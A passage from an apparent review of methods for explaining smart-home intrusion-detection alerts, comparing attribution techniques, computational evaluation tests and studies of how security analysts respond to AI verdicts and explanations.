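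LIME usually presents its results as ranges of values, such as a duration above a certain number of seconds, and marks each as evidence for an attack or for normal traffic. Ramkumar, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosing Unknown Attacks in Smart Homes Using Abductive Reasoning*, tried LIME and SHAP on attacks against smart-home devices. They considered LIME's format better for single alerts than SHAP, which left them unsure why features mattered and what their normal values were. Their model was a random forest (a collection of many decision trees), not a neural network, but LIME treats both the same way.

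The results were still hard to interpret. When attackers flooded a Philips Hue Bridge, a hub for smart lights, with web requests, LIME treated the presence of web traffic as evidence that flows were harmless. It treated the time between packets as evidence of normal traffic in one attack flow and of an attack in another. For an Echo Dot speaker under a Mirai flood, the model correctly flagged the attack, but most of the ten top-ranked features pointed towards normal traffic.

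An explanation that marks the strongest features as "normal" may still be faithful to an alert, because many weak features together can outweigh a few strong ones. It may also come from a simple formula that poorly matches the detector's score. The reader cannot tell which without knowing how close the match is, so an app should check it and withhold explanations that fit badly. A non-expert user would also need to know that a feature marked "normal" does not mean the device is safe.

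### Integrated Gradients and other methods that use the network's weights

A gradient measures how much the score would change if one input changed slightly. Training a neural network already relies on gradients, so they are quick to compute. The gradient at the flagged flow alone is a poor explanation because the function that turns the network's output into a score between 0 and 1 flattens out when the detector is confident. At a score of *s*, its slope is *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.09 at 0.90 and only 0.001 at 0.999. The detector's most confident alerts would therefore appear to have almost no reasons behind them.

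Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published in 2017, avoids this by starting from a baseline input *x*′ and moving in a straight line to the flagged flow *x*. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IG<sub>i</sub>(x) = (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x<sub>i</sub> dα

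Here *F* is the detector's score and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the flow. For the doorbell, let *a* and *b* be the duration and SYN count on a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is the flagged value, and suppose that the score is 0.10 + 0.30*a* + 0.20*b* + 0.30*ab*. This formula reproduces the four scores from the first reference traffic. Along the line, the gradient for duration grows from 0.30 to 0.60 and averages 0.45, and the gradient for the SYN count grows from 0.20 to 0.50 and averages 0.35. These averages match SHAP's results because the formula is simple, but the two methods often disagree on a real neural network.

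Arreche and Abdallah mention two principles behind the method. Sensitivity requires any feature that contributes to the outcome to receive a non-zero attribution. Implementation invariance requires two networks with identical outputs to receive identical attributions, however their weights are arranged. They also describe two related methods. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation passes the score backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it so that the total stays the same. DeepLIFT also preserves the total but adds a rule for dividing it, based on differences from a reference input.

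The choice of baseline can hide a reason for an alert. A feature with the same value in the flow and the baseline always gets an attribution of zero, because *x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*′<sub>i</sub> is zero. This matters because unusually low values can cause alerts. Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic (2018), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that the harmless connections their detector mistook for denial-of-service attacks all lasted zero seconds. With a baseline of zero seconds, Integrated Gradients would attribute none of those false alarms to duration.

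As with SHAP, a resident would need to know what the flow is being compared with. A home detector could use the device's own past traffic. The MADEA prototype already records a profile of each device's normal behaviour, so an app built this way could describe the doorbell's flow as "much longer than this doorbell's connections usually last", a reason that a resident could at least understand.

### LEMNA and xNIDS: methods built for security

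SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients are general methods, but security researchers have also designed their own. Wenbo Guo and colleagues introduced LEMNA in 2018, mainly for networks that analyse program code and malicious files. Like LIME, it makes altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the detector's scores on those copies, but it differs from LIME in two ways.

LEMNA fits a mixture of several weighted sums, because a single one can be a poor match for a detector's boundary, and explains the flagged input with the sum that suits it best. It also limits how much the weights of neighbouring features may differ, by requiring that Σ<sub>j</sub> |β<sub>j</sub> − β<sub>j−1</sub>|, added up over all the sums in the mixture, stay below a set value. This makes sense for program code, where neighbouring bytes often belong to the same instruction. The columns of a flow record have no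 such order, so the benefit for a home detector is less obvious. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) adds that LEMNA does not support detectors with more than two classes, so it could help to explain why the doorbell's flow looked like an attack, but not why the alert called it a scan rather than a flood.

xNIDS, which Feng Wei and colleagues published in 2023, addresses a problem specific to network traffic. Some detectors, including Kitsune, base each score partly on earlier packets, so an explanation of the latest input alone misses part of the cause. xNIDS approximates the detector's memory with a short run of recent inputs, varies them, and looks for a small set of features that accounts for the score. It keeps or drops related features together.

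xNIDS can then turn the result into a defence rule, for example one that blocks a particular address from contacting the doorbell. Such a rule comes closer to what a resident needs than a list of scores, because it proposes an action. The resident would still have to know what the rule might break and how to remove it. If the alert was false, a rule that faithfully reflects the detector's reasoning would block legitimate traffic.

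### Rules and decision trees that imitate the detector

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. To make a surrogate, a developer runs the detector on many flows, records its verdicts and trains a decision tree or a short list of rules to reproduce them. For a flagged flow, the app shows the rule or the branch of the tree that applies. The doorbell's alert might read "longer than ten minutes, with more than 50 SYN packets". To measure how well the surrogate *g* imitates the detector *f*, the developer calculates the share of flows on which they agree, (1/*N*) Σ **1**[*g*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) = *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)].

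Mane and Rao produced five rules for NSL-KDD, a set of connection records. A connection counts as an attack if it meets any of them. One rule flags every connection with faulty packet fragments. Another flags connections that use the ICMP protocol (which carries network error messages and "ping" requests) if the machine they reach has had few recent connections.

An expert could read and criticise these rules, but they do not explain the network, because the researchers' algorithm learned them from the labels in the data and not from the network's classifications. The rules were correct for 79.5% of the test records and the network for 82.4%, but they could still disagree often. They agree on 97% of records if their errors overlap as much as possible, and on only 62% if their errors do not overlap at all. Where they disagree, a rule cannot explain the network's classification, and even where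 they agree, the network may have used different features.

Mane and Rao's network missed 29% of the attacks in the test data, and explaining its output does not lower that rate. They nevertheless write that explanation techniques can turn an untrustworthy model into a trustworthy one.

They also tried explaining alerts to security analysts by example. The ProtoDash algorithm finds training records that resemble the flagged one and gives each a weight. In their example, one of the five selected records had 94% of the total weight. The output was a table of feature values, which would not help a resident, but a vendor could use the same idea to show what happened after similar alerts in other homes.

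### The smallest change that would remove the alert

A smallest-change explanation (researchers often call it counterfactual) identifies how the flow would have to differ for the detector to reach another verdict. Marino and colleagues look for a modified flow *x̂* that solves

minimise (x̂ − x<sub>0</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Q (x̂ − x<sub>0</sub>), subject to the detector assigning x̂ to the chosen class and x<sub>min</sub> ≤ x̂ ≤ x<sub>max</sub>

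Here *x*<sub>0</sub> is the original flow. The matrix *Q* sets how much a change in each feature counts, and the limits keep each feature within the range of the training data. The explanation is the difference between *x*<sub>0</sub> and *x̂*. For the doorbell, the score would fall from 0.90 to the threshold of 0.80 if the duration moved about a tenth of the way back towards the baseline and the SYN count moved slightly less than that.

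Marino and colleagues applied the method to records that their detectors had misclassified, with the correct class as the target. For normal connections mistaken for denial-of-service attacks, the average changes pointed to many connections to the same machine, very short durations and few successful logins. The researchers call the explanation satisfactory and note that an expert would also find these features suspicious. But these were false alarms, and a resident who read the same reasons would probably become more confident that an attack was under way.

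In a home, nobody knows the correct class in advance, but an app could still compute what would have made the flow look harmless. Mane and Rao recommend this kind of explanation for end users, using the example of a bank customer who wants to know why a loan application failed and what to change. But a resident does not control the duration of the doorbell's connections, and wants the attack to stop rather than the alert. An attacker, who does control those features, could use the same information to avoid detection. Marino and colleagues adapted their method from one that finds inputs to fool a detector.

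The changes can also be too small to be meaningful. When Marino and colleagues plotted the original and modified records, the two sets looked the same. Units are another difficulty. Mane and Rao used a similar method, the Contrastive Explanations Method, and found that three changes turned a normal record into an attack with a probability of 0.82. One change raised the duration to 0.02, which means 2% of the longest duration in the data, not 0.02 seconds. A non-expert user would need ordinary units and a clear statement that the change is hypothetical, not a suggested repair.

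### Detectors that produce their own reasons

Post-hoc methods can describe a detector wrongly because they are separate from it. An alternative is to build the explanation into the detector. The ideal is a glass-box model, whose workings a person can inspect and understand. Two recent designs for intrusion detection come closer to this than an ordinary neural network, though both still contain parts that nobody can interpret.

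DeepWeave (Saad, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026) combines a neural network with rules that the software derives automatically by comparing each type of attack with normal traffic. A condition in a rule might be that the rate of SYN packets exceeds a threshold τ, which the software takes from the upper end of the range in normal traffic. The software gives each condition a score between 0 and 1, usually σ(κ(*v* − τ)), where *v* is the measured value, σ squashes the result into that range, and κ sets how sharply the score rises around the threshold.

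Every rule has a role. A sufficient rule is precise enough to identify an attack by itself, a helper rule can only support other evidence, and a disqualifier blocks a verdict. A coupling policy then determines how the rules and the network interact. Under the policy called Guarded, the support for attack type *c* is

C<sub>c</sub> = N<sub>c</sub> ∧ (S<sub>c</sub> ∨ H<sub>c</sub>)

One policy raises an alert only if the network (*N*) recognises the attack and at least one sufficient (*S*) or helper (*H*) rule applies. Other policies let a sufficient rule raise an alert alone, or use the rules only when the network's output is inconclusive.

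The explanation is the proof, a record of the rules, values and thresholds that led to the verdict. In one example, the detector reports a SYN flood because the SYN rate is very high (probability 0.94) and repeated connection attempts were never completed (0.88). If the program treats these conditions as independent, the rule holds with a probability of 0.94 × 0.88, or about 0.83. The network must also recognise a SYN flood here, and the proof includes the network's probability without explaining it, so the explanation is faithful but incomplete.

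The researchers compared DeepWeave's reasons with those that Integrated Gradients and SHAP gave for an ordinary neural network on the same flows.

| Attack | DeepWeave's rule | Top feature, Integrated Gradients | Top feature, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | Destination port 8080 and a certain range of initial window size | Destination port | Source port |
| Password guessing | Destination port 21 and a certain range of minimum segment size | Forward PSH flags | Forward PSH flags |
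| Denial of service | Destination port 80 and variation in the length of returning packets | Variation in packet length | Variation in packet length |
| Port scan | Rate of returning packets and a certain range of initial window size | Destination port | Total returning packets |

The ordinary network classed the botnet and password-guessing flows as harmless, so the attributions in those two rows explain missed attacks. For the botnet flow and the port scan, Integrated Gradients and SHAP also identify different features as most important, although they explain the same network. DeepWeave's rules are more specific but not necessarily more meaningful, since real botnets can use ports other than 8080. Saad and colleagues warn that some conditions, particularly port numbers, reflect the test data and may not apply elsewhere.

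A vendor could adapt the design to a home by resetting the thresholds from the household's own normal traffic, without rewriting the rules. A resident would still need to see the rule in plain words, with the normal value next to the measured one, and to know whether the rule alone was enough to raise the alert.

During training, the XSEC architecture of Shreekumar and colleagues learns several typical patterns, or prototypes, for each class, rather than using written rules. It also learns a mask for each prototype that selects a few features.

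1. Each mask *m*<sub>j</sub> keeps some of the flow's features and sets the others to zero, which gives *q*<sub>j</sub> = *x* ⊙ *m*<sub>j</sub>.
2. A neural network *f* converts each masked flow into a list of numbers, and the software measures how close the list is to prototype *p*<sub>j</sub>. With *d*<sub>j</sub> as the squared distance, the similarity is *s*<sub>j</sub> = log((*d*<sub>j</sub> + 1) / (*d*<sub>j</sub> + ε)), where ε is a small constant. A closer match gives a higher similarity.
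3. A final layer calculates the class from the similarities alone.
4. The explanation adds up the masks of the best-matching prototypes for that class, each multiplied by its similarity: *w* = Σ *s*<sub>j</sub>*m*<sub>j</sub>.

Suppose the doorbell's flow matches one attack prototype, which uses duration and SYN count, with a similarity of 4, and another, which uses only SYN count, with a similarity of 2. The explanation gives SYN count a score of 6 and duration a score of 4. The masks are fixed after training and the calculation involves no random sampling, so the same flow always gets the same explanation. But every feature in a mask receives equal credit, even if the network *f* relied almost entirely on one of them. The prototypes are lists of abstract numbers, so an app could not show them to a resident as examples of attacks.

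A case study by Shreekumar and colleagues shows that an explanation can accurately report a detector's reason even when the reason is a bad one. On their network data, XSEC gave weight to MIN_TTL, the lowest value of a counter that each router on a packet's route reduces by one. Most harmless flows in the data had a value of 31, while attacks often had higher values. The researchers say this pattern is specific to the dataset. It probably reflects how someone set up the machines, so a detector that relied on it in a home could be wrong. A resident could not spot the problem, so experts would have to remove such features before the product reached homes.

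### Explaining the event instead of the detector

Ramkumar and colleagues used SHAP and LIME as benchmarks for their own diagnosis method. Their method compares the suspicious traffic with a written description of how the home should behave, rather than identifying which features raised the score. The description includes security requirements such as "devices do not communicate with malicious endpoints".

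When the detector flags an event, the software adds it to the description and checks for a contradiction. If there is none, it dismisses the event as harmless. Otherwise it removes the requirements one at a time, and the one whose removal resolves the contradiction is the diagnosis. For the flood against the Philips Hue Bridge, the software reports the broken requirement (traffic volume from multiple sources should not exceed a learned threshold) and identifies a distributed denial-of-service attack.

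Residents could add requirements themselves. In one example, the owner specifies that nobody should use the smart speaker between 23:00 and 04:00. If the speaker sends commands at 23:00, the alert cites that rule. Residents can check this explanation much more easily than one based on ACK_Flag_Cnt, because they know who was awake.

The diagnosis does not explain why the detector flagged the traffic, and the detector may have done so for an unrelated reason. The diagnosis also depends on facts that the detector does not supply, such as whether the device is still working, how many machines are sending traffic and whether an address has a bad reputation. The researchers wrote software to add these facts, which they got by inspecting the traffic and using the labels in the data. They assumed that attacks had disabled the devices. Even with these additions, the system correctly diagnosed only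 12% of the flagged traffic in a web-request flood against one camera, whose ordinary video stream resembled the attack.

A resident could provide some of the missing facts. If the app reports that an attack has disabled the camera but the camera is still showing live video, the resident has good evidence that the diagnosis is wrong.

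## Tests of explanations that involve no users

Researchers who add an explanation method to a detector usually plot the feature scores for a few flows, remark that the top features are ones an expert would expect, and write that users will now trust the system. Mane and Rao relied on plots and tables of this sort to claim that explanations can make an untrustworthy model trustworthy. Other researchers run computational tests, which measure an explanation without showing it to anyone. These tests can help establish whether an explanation accurately describes the detector and how long it takes to compute, but they cannot settle whether a resident would trust the detector to the right degree.

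### Trust claimed without a test

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review in computer security), Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2023) went through more than 300 papers on explainable machine learning in security and classified 75 of them. In 58% of the 75, the explanations were meant to help people who work with a model's output. Yet only 14% of the literature included a user study, and the median study had eight participants.

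The 14% is a rough figure because Nadeem and colleagues seem to apply it to the user-help papers in one place and to all 75 reviewed papers in another. It could mean about six studies or about ten. They chose the 75 papers to represent each area of security, and the newest are from 2022.

Nadeem and colleagues attribute the shortage of user studies to the expense of analysts' time. Researchers instead test faithfulness and speed, which a computer can measure alone, or discuss a few examples themselves. When they pick the examples, they can also leave out the ones that failed. In 17 cases the researchers did not specify whom the explanation was for. Nadeem and colleagues recommend user studies with experts or lay people, because people are unlikely to use an explanation they cannot understand, even if it is correct.

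Munilla and Khammas (2026), in *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, write that explanations "create trust in the decisions made", but their study had no human participants. Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) want explanations that analysts can inspect, trust and act upon, but illustrate theirs with a few example flows. On two of these flows, their XSEC detector ranked MIN_TTL, the feature that separates attacks from harmless traffic in their data, among its top three. LIME and SHAP placed it between 8th and 31st. But LIME and SHAP were explaining a different neural network, and if that network relied less on MIN_TTL, their low rankings were correct.

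Saad and colleagues caution that "faithful proofs do not guarantee analyst utility" and call for studies that measure analysts' comprehension and decisions.

### Removing the features that an explanation lists

The usual test of faithfulness is to alter the features that an explanation ranks highest and see what happens to the verdict. If the explanation of the doorbell's alert names duration and SYN count, the tester changes those two values and scores the flow again. Shreekumar and colleagues use three versions of the test:

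- They keep the top features and randomise the rest. If the explanation is faithful, the verdict should stay the same.
- They randomise the top features and keep the rest. The verdict should change.
- They copy the top features into a flow of another class. That flow should now get the original verdict.

Each version of the test measures the share of altered flows that get the original verdict. On network-intrusion flows, XSEC did best when the top features were kept or copied, and a method called Occlusion did best when they were randomised. Occlusion produces its explanations by altering features and watching the score, so the test largely repeats Occlusion's own procedure.

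Saad and colleagues ran a removal test on DeepWeave, their system that combines a neural network with rules. They compared its explanations with Integrated Gradients and SHAP explanations of an ordinary neural network. The table shows how much of the original verdict's probability remained after they removed the highest-ranked items.

| Explanation | 1 removed | 3 removed | 5 removed | 10 removed | Average size |
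|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWeave's rule | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2.4 conditions |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 28 features |
| SHAP | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 16 features |

The last column counts the conditions in DeepWeave's rule and, for the other two methods, the features needed to cover 90% of the total attribution.

DeepWeave's design nearly guarantees its large drop. Under the Guarded policy used here, the detector cannot confirm an attack unless at least one rule applies, so removing the rule's conditions removes something the verdict needs. An ordinary network has no such requirement, and it may spread its evidence over dozens of related features and stay confident when it loses one. An explanation that spreads its scores over 28 features may describe that network accurately. The test therefore shows that DeepWeave's verdicts have short explanations,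 but not that the other two explanations are wrong. Integrated Gradients and SHAP can be compared more fairly because they explained the same network. Removing ten features lowered the probability further with Integrated Gradients' ranking than with SHAP's.

Removing a feature and then retraining the model is a different test. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) trained several detectors on CICIoT2023, a public dataset recorded with 105 smart devices. One was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its built-in importance ranking gave heavy weight to a feature called Number, whose median was 10 in harmless records and 100 in attacks. These round values may come from how the dataset's makers cut up the recordings, though Tolay's checks neither prove nor rule out such a flaw.

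Tolay then removed the Number feature and retrained the model on the same records. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of attacks caught, fell by only 0.00002. The first model may have relied on Number, but other features contained the same information. Two equally accurate detectors can therefore base the same alert on different features, and a resident who changed products could see the explanation change even though nothing in the home had.

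### Sparsity and completeness

A sparse explanation puts most of its weight on a few features. To measure sparsity, Munilla and Khammas rescale an explanation's scores to run from 0 to 1, calculate the share of features that score at or below each threshold in that range, and take the area under the resulting curve. For a detector with ten features, the area is 0.85 if eight features score 0, one scores 0.5 and one scores 1. It is about 0.5 if the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

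One study tested SHAP and LIME on four kinds of model and three public datasets of attacks on connected devices. The BoT-IoT dataset simulates household devices such as a fridge and a thermostat. Neither method consistently gave sparser explanations. For an ordinary neural network on the Edge-IIoT data, SHAP scored 0.93 for sparsity and LIME 0.78, but for a convolutional network on BoT-IoT, LIME scored 0.67 and SHAP 0.45.

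A high sparsity score doesn't make an explanation easy to read. Sparsity is measured as a proportion of all features, so, as Shreekumar and colleagues point out, 50 important features out of 500 score the same as 10 out of 100. The score also doesn't reflect what the features mean. An explanation consisting only of ACK_Flag_Cnt would be as sparse as possible but useless to a resident.

Researchers use "completeness" for at least two properties. For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, it often means that the attributions add up to the difference between the detector's score and the baseline. Tolay checked this sum for SHAP on 50 flows and found errors of a few millionths, but noted that a correct sum does not make the attributions meaningful.

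Munilla and Khammas test whether explanations agree with an attack on the detector. They run DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for the smallest change to an input that flips the detector's classification. An explanation passes if at least one of its top features is among those DeepFool changed. SHAP passed more often than LIME on all three datasets. The test is lenient because one match is enough and DeepFool can change many features slightly.

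### The same flow explained twice

To measure stability across seeds, the tester runs the explanation method twice with different random starting points and compares the two lists of top features. Shreekumar and colleagues counted how many of the top ten features appeared in both lists. They ran this test on network-intrusion flows, which have 39 features.

| Method | Sparsity | Overlap of top ten in two runs | Time for all test flows |
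|---|---|---|---|
| XSEC | 0.82 | 1.00 | 5 s |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 1.00 | 28 s |
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.42 | 40 s |
| SHAP | 0.89 | 0.53 | 294 s |
| LEMNA | 0.89 | 0.74 | 1,061 s |

Methods that rely on random samples were less stable. LIME's overlap of 0.42 was not far above the 0.26 average for two lists of ten drawn at random from 39 features. A resident who opened the same alert twice could see six of its ten reasons replaced.

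A vendor could hide the problem by fixing the random starting point, which would make the two lists identical but no more accurate. A bad explanation, such as one that lists the same ten features for every flow, can also easily be perfectly stable.

Explanations can also change when the vendor retrains the detector. When Saad and colleagues trained their models five times, DeepWeave used the same winning rule for 96.4% of flows, while Integrated Gradients ranked the same feature first for only 24.3% and SHAP for 18.8%. DeepWeave's rules seem to have stayed fixed while the neural part changed, which would explain much of its advantage. The low figures for the other methods may reflect real differences between the five networks, in which case their explanations should have changed.

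Tolay measured how stable the explanations were under small changes to the traffic, using 100 flows, half of them attacks. Tolay altered nine measurements, such as the packet rate and the time between packets, by around 1% of their usual spread, and kept an altered flow only if the verdict stayed the same and the attack score moved by no more than 0.05. Tolay then compared the top five features before and after the change. Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so replacing one feature out of five gives 4/6, or 0.67.

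The average overlap was 0.89 for a random forest, 0.87 for a single decision tree and 0.78 for XGBoost. In all three models, attribution sizes drifted more for attacks than for harmless flows. For XGBoost, the drift was 0.24 for attacks and 0.13 for harmless flows, on a scale where 0 means no change. If an app showed attributions to two decimal places, a tiny change in the traffic could therefore alter the digits. Tolay did not test any neural networks.

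### When someone tampers with the flow

Munilla and Khammas use "robustness" to mean stability against changes chosen to mislead the detector. They applied DeepFool to 100 flows from each dataset and compared the top ten features before and after. The last column of the table shows the overlap expected between two random lists, calculated from the number of features in each dataset.

| Dataset | Features | SHAP | LIME | Two random lists |
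|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoT | 63 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| N-BaIoT | 115 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| BoT-IoT | 19 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

Munilla and Khammas conclude that LIME's rankings are more robust than SHAP's. But DeepFool tries to change a flow until the verdict flips. The reasons a flow looks harmless ought to differ from the reasons it looked like an attack, so a list that stays the same after the flip may be unfaithful. Consistent with this, both methods were steadiest on Edge-IIoT, where few verdicts flipped. On BoT-IoT, SHAP's lists overlapped slightly less than random ones would. LIME's figures for Edge-IIoT and BoT-IoT have identical confidence intervals, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

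In another test, Munilla and Khammas added a meaningless feature to the data before training. After the DeepFool attack, LIME ranked this feature at or near the top, while SHAP did so less. They count this against LIME, reasoning that the feature was irrelevant to the classification. However, neural networks sometimes learn accidental patterns, and if this one had learned to use the added feature, a high ranking would have been correct.

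A cleaner test attacks only the explanation and leaves the verdict unchanged. Shreekumar and colleagues did this with data on phishing websites, not network traffic. The verdict stayed the same for over 99% of samples. The similarity between the old and new explanations, where 1 means identical, was 0.75 for XSEC and 0.13 for LIME. In a home, a similar attack could leave a correct alert in place but replace its reasons with harmless-looking ones, and the resident might then dismiss the alert. The attacker might need to know a lot about how the detector works internally.

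### Time per explanation

The times in the table of Shreekumar and colleagues' results are for the whole test set of about 4,000 flows, on a laptop. The researchers also ran xNIDS, which accounts for a detector's memory of earlier packets. It took about 7,200 seconds, or 1.8 seconds per flow, compared with 0.07 for SHAP and 0.001 for XSEC.

Whether 1.8 seconds is too long depends mostly on the number of alerts. In the earlier example of a home with 50,000 flows a day, a false positive rate of 13% produced 6,500 false alerts, which xNIDS would take more than three hours a day to explain on a laptop. At a rate of 0.1%, there would be 50 false alerts, which would take a minute and a half. A router would take longer in either case.

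The time needed to compute explanations also depends on the type of detector. Tolay computed 5,000 SHAP explanations in 700.8 seconds for a random forest and 1.47 seconds for XGBoost, although the two models detected attacks about equally well. Tolay projects that explaining all 3.1 million test flows would take 120 hours for the random forest and 15 minutes for XGBoost.

The random forest, the slower model, could still be the better choice in a home. It flagged 0.23% of harmless flows and XGBoost flagged 0.46%, which would mean about 113 and 230 false alerts a day at 50,000 flows. Explaining the random forest's 113 would take 16 seconds on Tolay's computer. The explanations would take a long time only if the software explained every flow instead of every alert.

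Missed attacks raise no alerts, so explaining only the alerts leaves them out. One policy that Tolay tested also explains flows with a low but noticeable attack score, which covers about 95% of missed attacks. For XGBoost, this policy saved 23% of the computing when half the flows were attacks, but only 3% when nearly all were. An analyst might look through explanations of flows that raised no alert, but a resident has little reason to.

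### Explanations that depend on impossible flows

LIME and SHAP score altered copies of a flow. Some of these copies are impossible, such as a UDP flow with SYN packets, which exist only in TCP. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues consider two detectors that give the same scores to every possible flow and differ only on impossible ones. No household could tell them apart, but an explanation method that tries impossible flows may give different reasons for the two. They prove that a method restricted to possible flows gives the same explanation for both. Their rules for possible flows include that durations cannot be negative, that an average must lie between the minimum and the maximum, and that TCP-only fields must be zero in other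 protocols.

They then adapted four explanation methods to follow such rules as far as possible. For LIME, they repaired every altered copy before the detector scored it. For Integrated Gradients, they replaced the all-zero baseline with a real flow from the training data, although the path from that flow to the flagged one can still break rules. They compared the standard and adapted versions on four datasets, with a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost.

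Standard LIME gave the same top features on every run in 6 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model. In those six, adapted LIME's overlap averaged 0.575 and ranged from 0.39 to 0.86. Standard LIME's perfect scores therefore depended on how it chose its altered copies. The adapted version changed both the sampling and the repair, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the impossible flows from that of the new sampling.

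Stability scores also depend heavily on the set-up. UNSW-NB15 was one of the datasets on which standard LIME was perfectly stable, but Shreekumar and colleagues measured an overlap of only 0.42 for LIME on an extended version of it, with different features and a different network.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues also measured faithfulness. They replaced top-ranked features with their average values and calculated how well the attributions matched the resulting changes in the detector's score, on a scale from 1 (perfect agreement) to −1 (the reverse). Adapting LIME changed the sign of this measure in 5 of the 12 combinations, including all four with a neural network. The table shows the averages for the neural networks.

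| Method | Standard version | Adapted version |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

The test is weak evidence that adapting LIME made it worse, because it has the same flaw as the methods being tested. Replacing one feature with its average can create an impossible flow, such as one whose average packet is larger than its largest, and the detector's reaction to such a flow is a poor standard for judging either version of LIME. Every removal test has this problem unless the replacement values follow the rules of the network.

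Different methods also gave different results for the same detector. For the neural network trained on NSL-KDD, LIME's and SHAP's feature rankings had a correlation of −0.14, so a feature ranked high by one was slightly more likely to be ranked low by the other. The resident would see whichever ranking the vendor's software computed.

### Faithful but useless, plausible but false

An explanation could pass every test in this section and still leave a resident unable to tell a real attack from a false alarm. Two alerts in the XSEC case study illustrate this. Shreekumar and colleagues list the features that mattered most to each.

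| Feature | Real attack | Harmless flow flagged as an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Packets of 128 to 256 bytes | 0 | 0 |
| Incoming packets | 2 | 2 |
| MIN_TTL | 254 | 254 |
| Longest packet, in bytes | 100 | 44 |
| Bytes per second returned | not listed | 0 |

Both explanations may be entirely faithful. They look alike because the detector treated the two flows alike, which is also why it misclassified one of them. Only information from outside the detector can show which classification is wrong. A resident has such information when an explanation cites a camera sending video at three in the morning, but not when it cites a time-to-live of 254.

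A plausible explanation can be false because it can match the reader's expectations without matching how the detector works. Suppose an app attached the sentence "this device contacted many others in a short time" to every alert about a scan. Experts would approve, since scans usually look like that, and the sentence would often be true of the traffic. But if the detector had actually relied on MIN_TTL, it would miss scans with ordinary values and flag harmless flows with high ones, while the resident trusted it to recognize scans by the number of devices contacted.

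Checking explanations against expert knowledge can favor the wrong ones. If a detector relies on MIN_TTL when it shouldn't, an explanation that named this feature would look odd to an expert. One that cited familiar signs of attack instead would look better but hide the defect.

A simple check can expose some explanations that do not reflect the network. The tester scrambles the network's weights, or trains a new network on shuffled labels, and computes the explanations again. If they barely change, they cannot have described what the original network learned.

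## Studies with security professionals

Several research groups have studied how security professionals, mostly analysts in a security operations centre, respond to alerts and explanations. These analysts monitor an organisation's networks, and much of their work is triage, a quick first judgement of whether to dismiss an alert or escalate it for investigation. Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, reports that one American university's monitoring system flagged about 10,000 notable events a day, of which two to four were real incidents.

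### Explanations that lowered trust

In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 139 people on a routine security task, blocking malicious internet domains with the help of an AI system. Each person worked under only one condition, so no participant could compare the system with and without explanations.

The explanations did not raise trust, and people who knew the field reported less trust after working with the system that included them. The explanations did not improve performance either, although they did not make the task feel more demanding. Based on participants' comments, Roch and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people apply their own criteria, and that showing them the AI's decision boundary can create ambiguity and mistrust.

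An experiment of this size could miss a small benefit. Even with only two equal groups of about 70, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. But its results do not support the common claim that explanations build trust.

It is harder to say whether the lower trust was a bad result. Suppose an AI system gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. Without explanations, people accept 72 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones, so they make 76 correct decisions (72 accepted and 4 rejected). With explanations, they trust the system less and accept 62 right and 6 wrong ones, which also makes 76 correct decisions. They now catch 14 of the 20 errors instead of 4, but reject 18 good recommendations instead of 8. That could be a good exchange in security, where a missed attack usually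 does more harm than a needless block. Lower trust could also mean that people reject good advice without catching more errors, or that they complain about the system but use it as before. A trust score can't distinguish these cases, so a study has to include wrong advice and count how often people accept it.

### What analysts did with planted mistakes

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, but the 167 analysts in the trial came from outside the company. Each judged 25 real emails as malicious or harmless and earned more for speed and accuracy. A control group worked without the AI agent. A second group saw the agent's verdicts with a short written reason for each, and learned beforehand that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its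 "harmless" verdicts were correct. A third group got the emails in the agent's order of priority but did not know an AI was involved.

The agent judged every original email correctly, so Bono planted two mistakes in each analyst's queue. The agent appeared to have judged one harmless email malicious and one malicious email harmless. Both false verdicts came with plausible reasons. For example, a malicious email impersonating Microsoft 365 received the reason the agent had given for a harmless Microsoft 365 email.

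The table shows how often analysts classified each kind of email correctly.

| Agent's verdict | Emails in each queue | Correct without the agent | Correct with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", and right | 4 | 82% | 88% |
| "Harmless", and right | 19 | 65% | 86% |
| "Malicious", but wrong | 1 | 52% | 46% |
| "Harmless", but wrong | 1 | 83% | 54% |

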